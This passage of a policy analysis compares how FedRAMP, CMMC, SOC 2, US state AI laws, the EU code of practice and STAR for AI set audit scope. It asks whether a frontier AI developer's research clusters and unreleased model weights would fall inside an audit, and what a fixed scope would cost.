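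The rule replaces an older approach to boundaries. It has applied to new certifications under 20x, FedRAMP's newer route, since July 2026, and will apply to those under Rev5, the older route, from January 2027.

FedRAMP also tries to keep irrelevant systems out of scope. It warned in an earlier draft that including minor supporting services creates unnecessary work for providers, assessors and agencies. A provider can narrow the scope further by running a separate copy of its service for government customers. The provider may send agencies material about systems outside the scope, but must mark it clearly and keep it separate from the certified service.

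If an AI developer sold its API to federal agencies, the scope would include the API's servers, databases and logs. It is less clear whether the research cluster would be in scope. Someone who tampered with a model there could cause it to leak or corrupt an agency's data, but the developer could reply that this isn't "likely", especially if it tests every model that arrives from the cluster. An assessor would have better grounds than a SOC 2 auditor to argue for including the cluster, because the rule covers effects on the data as well as the places that hold it. If part of the cluster held only models that no agency used, the rule would probably not cover that part.

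### Defense contractors

The US Department of Defense uses the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) to check how contractors protect its information, mainly controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret. eCFR's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024) sets out three levels, and the department selects the level for each contract. Level 2 has 110 security requirements. Contractors assess themselves against these or hire an approved outside assessor, depending on the contract. Level 3 adds 24 requirements, which government assessors check.

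At Level 2, the contractor sorts its systems into categories. The table leaves out the category for equipment that nobody can fully secure, such as some factory machines.

| System | What the assessor does at Level 2 |
|---|---|
| Handles the controlled information | Checks all 110 requirements |
| Provides security for the systems in scope | Checks the relevant requirements |
| Could handle the information, but company policy forbids it | Reviews the security plan, and can make a limited check if something raises questions |
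| Cannot handle the information, is separate from systems that do, and provides no security for them | Nothing, but the contractor must be ready to justify the exclusion |

The third row shows the biggest difference between CMMC and SOC 2. If a developer tells its SOC 2 auditor that policy forbids customer data on the research cluster, and the auditor finds no sign of such data there, the auditor has little reason to look further. Under CMMC, the cluster would still be in scope if it could receive the controlled information, even if nobody intended to put it there. The Level 2 check is light, and the rules don't allow it to add materially to the assessment's length or cost. At Level 3, the Department of Defense treats such a system as if it did handle the information.

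Contractors reduce the scope by confining the information to a separate set of machines. They can also let staff work through a remote desktop, because a laptop is out of scope if it only sends keyboard and mouse input and displays the screen of an in-scope machine.

The information remains subject to scrutiny when a contractor outsources its handling. A cloud provider that handles it must meet FedRAMP requirements, and the contractor's own assessment covers the services of any other outside provider that handles it. In a SOC 2 report, a developer could carve out either kind of supplier.

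CMMC would apply to a research cluster if a developer used the cluster to adapt a model with controlled documents. The adapted weights might reproduce parts of those documents, so the developer would also have to consider whether each copy of the weights counts as controlled information. The rules may not settle every case. TrustedSec, a security consultancy that sells help with reducing CMMC scope, says the official sources occasionally contradict each other.

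### If scope followed the weights

A rule modeled on these schemes could cover every system that stores, processes or transmits the weights of a developer's most capable models, and the systems that protect them. A broader version could also cover every system that can send requests to those models. The table applies both versions to a typical developer.

| System | Scope follows the weights | Scope also follows access to the model | What isolation could achieve |
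|---|---|---|---|
| Research cluster | In | In | Takes out only the parts that never hold the weights |
| Internal model endpoint | In, because its servers load the weights | In | Nothing while it serves one of these models |
| Production service | In, for the servers that run the model | In | Takes out systems such as billing |
| Machine running an evaluation script | Out, if it can't reach the weights | In, if the script calls the model | Takes it out of the broader scope only if it loses access to the model |
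| Researcher's laptop | Out, if it only displays a remote session | In, if the researcher can use the model from it | The same |
| Company-wide sign-on | In, because it protects the cluster | In | Nothing, unless the cluster has its own login system |
| Payroll | Out, if separate | Out, if separate | Takes it out completely |

The developer couldn't exclude its research cluster by putting a firewall around it, because the weights would still be inside. It could reduce the scope by deleting old checkpoints, keeping weights off laptops and moving small experiments to other machines. Each step would reduce both the audit work and the number of copies a thief could steal. With SOC 2, the developer can avoid the same work by leaving the cluster outside the system boundary, which doesn't improve security.

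A rule about stored weights mainly addresses theft. CMMC can exempt a laptop that only displays a remote session because the sensitive files stay elsewhere, but a researcher can still misuse a model through such a session. The broader rule would cover that risk, but it would need a limit because customers also send requests to the developer's models, and an auditor should not have to inspect every customer's computer. A workable version would probably cover each interface that the developer runs, including its user list, settings and logs, but not every machine that connects to it.

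Either rule would cover an internal endpoint with 400 users, whether or not management wanted it in scope. But a scoping rule only determines which systems the auditor examines. The auditor would also need a requirement that someone review the endpoint's logs to discover that the security team had stopped doing so.

Someone would also have to decide which models count. Without a threshold, a small open model on an engineer's laptop would bring the laptop into scope. American state laws offer one possible threshold, 10^26 computing operations used in training. A checkpoint from early in a training run might fall below it even if the finished model would not.

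### What the law requires for unreleased models

California, New York and the EU have rules that affect unreleased models, but none requires a regular outside audit of how a developer controls access to those models. Illinois has passed a law that will require annual audits from 2028.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Published framework | Regular outside audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 1, 2026 | Required | Not required |
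| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Required | Not required |
| Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Signed; takes effect January 1, 2027 | Required from 2028 | Required annually from 2028 |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary | Relies mainly on reports to the EU's AI Office | Not required |

#### California

Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a law firm, describes SB 53 as a disclosure and reporting law. The law's strictest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models above the 10^26 threshold. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires these developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe how the developer protects unreleased weights from unauthorized changes or transfers, including by insiders, and how it manages catastrophic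 risks from its own use of its models.

A developer therefore can't leave unreleased models out of its framework, though it can leave them out of a SOC 2 report. But it still decides what to promise. It can also redact what it publishes to protect trade secrets or security, so an outsider may not learn which systems the promises cover.

An earlier version of the bill would have required annual third-party audits from 2030, according to the California State Assembly. Legislators also removed a requirement to publish risk assessments for internally used models, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. Developers now send confidential summaries of those assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose.

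The law also concerns much larger harms than most access controls do. It defines a catastrophic risk as one involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. If a researcher used an unreleased model to look for flaws in one company's website, the harm would probably fall well below that threshold. Developers must report critical safety incidents, but the definition includes theft of model weights only if it results in death or injury. A developer might therefore not have to report the theft of an unreleased model if nobody had yet been hurt.

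California has since passed two laws about AI auditors, but neither requires a developer to hire one (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). SB 813 sets up a voluntary system of state-approved verification organizations. AB 1405 creates a mandatory register of AI auditors, starting in 2029.

That could change, because in November 2026 the state published recommendations for mandatory independent testing and verification at every stage of training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The recommendations are not yet law, but if the state adopts them, a developer couldn't limit outside scrutiny to its finished products. The testing might still focus on how models behave and cover little of who can log in to the cluster.

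#### New York

Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and amendments in March 2026 that aligned it with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has almost the same provisions on unreleased weights and internal use as California's law, but is somewhat stricter in places. Developers must describe their practices "in detail", and the regulator must agree to any schedule for internal-use summaries other than every three months. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California.

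Earlier drafts of New York's RAISE Act required a third-party audit, but the final act does not, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The state's Department of Financial Services has broad authority to write detailed rules, so developers may still have to disclose more about their internal systems.

#### Illinois

Illinois kept the audit requirement in its AI safety law and became the first state to have one when Governor Pritzker signed the law in July 2026, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an independent auditor will check each year whether a large developer has followed its own published framework and the act's related requirements. The auditor must get all materials reasonably necessary for the work and must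 assess the developer's internal controls.

Because the framework has to cover unreleased weights and internal use, the audit has to cover more than a product. If a developer promises that two people approve every copy of an unreleased model's weights, the auditor can ask for approval records from the research cluster. The auditor has much less to test if the developer promises only "appropriate" access controls. SOC 2 has the same weakness because it relies on service commitments.

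The developer also chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The developer must publish the report, but with redactions, and the copies that state officials can request may be redacted too. The officials might learn that the developer had complied without learning which clusters the auditor examined.

#### The European Union

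The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose AI models. Developers can show that they comply through a voluntary code of practice or in other ways, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The European Commission (2025) limits the code's safety and security chapter to developers of models "with systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones.

The code comes closest to setting scope by where a model's weights are stored. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, it requires developers to keep a secure internal register of every device and location that stores an unreleased model's parameters, which include its weights. Developers must also prevent unauthorized copying to devices they don't manage and restrict physical access to the systems that hold the parameters. The research institute ALLAI lists protection against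 insider threats among the code's security measures.

Under the European Commission's text, these protections last until the developer securely deletes the parameters or makes them public. A model is exempt if it is less capable than one whose parameters anyone can download.

An auditor with that register could check whether a SOC 2 report covers every place that holds a model. But the code doesn't require a developer to give the register to an outside auditor each year. Signatories report on their risks and safeguards to the AI Office, the Commission's regulator for these models. The Commission's enforcement powers, which include requesting information, were due to begin on August 2, 2026. The Commission could presumably use them to ask about the register, but the public still wouldn't see it.

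### STAR for AI

STAR for AI is the Cloud Security Alliance's program of AI controls and registry entries. In its guidance, the Alliance tells auditors to confirm that the scope covers training environments, but the program doesn't set a binding minimum scope.

A company can answer the Level 1 questionnaire for selected products only, as OpenAI did in the wider STAR registry. Anthropic's Level 2 entry is based on its ISO 42001 certificate, and ISO 42001, like ISO 27001, lets the company determine the scope of its management system. A developer could therefore take part in the program and still leave out its research cluster.

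The Alliance could set a minimum scope by refusing to list a model developer whose audit excluded its training environments. A weaker rule could require each entry to print the exact scope, so that readers could see the exclusion.

### The costs of a fixed scope

Assessments are expensive even for an ordinary cloud service. *FedRAMP Authorization Boundary Complexity*, by the assessment firm Lazarus Alliance, draws on 12 assessments, which took a median of 42 business days and involved an average of about 3,400 pieces of evidence. In 11 of the 12, the assessors needed more evidence than the provider first supplied. The firm concludes that scope drives both cost and duration. Its sample is small, but a research cluster could easily be harder to assess because researchers change it so often.

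Frequent changes also make isolation harder to maintain. The PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI DSS Scoping and Segmentation Guidance for Modern Network Architectures* (2024) warns that networks are hard to keep separate in cloud environments, where the layout often changes. A developer might prove in January that some machines couldn't reach its model weights, then connect them to the cluster in February for an urgent experiment.

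A wider audit also exposes secrets to more people. An auditor on the research cluster might see the names of unannounced models, the size of training runs or details of new methods. Illinois lets developers restrict note-taking and copying, and require auditors to review material on the premises. Under CMMC, the contractor keeps the evidence files for six years, and government assessors at Level 3 record only each file's name and hash, a kind of checksum. These measures reduce the risk of a leak, but an auditor who can't take notes will find it harder to compare hundreds of access records.

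Fixed rules also go out of date. CMMC still relies on security requirements from 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The 10^26 threshold may become outdated if developers learn to train dangerous models with less computing power. SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring a state department to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year. The EU's exemption adjusts automatically as better models become public.

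*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. This is a good argument against a long list of required controls, since a rule written for employees' passwords may not suit thousands of AI agents. It is weaker against requiring auditors to examine every place that holds the weights, because developers will need to know where those places are whatever controls they use there.
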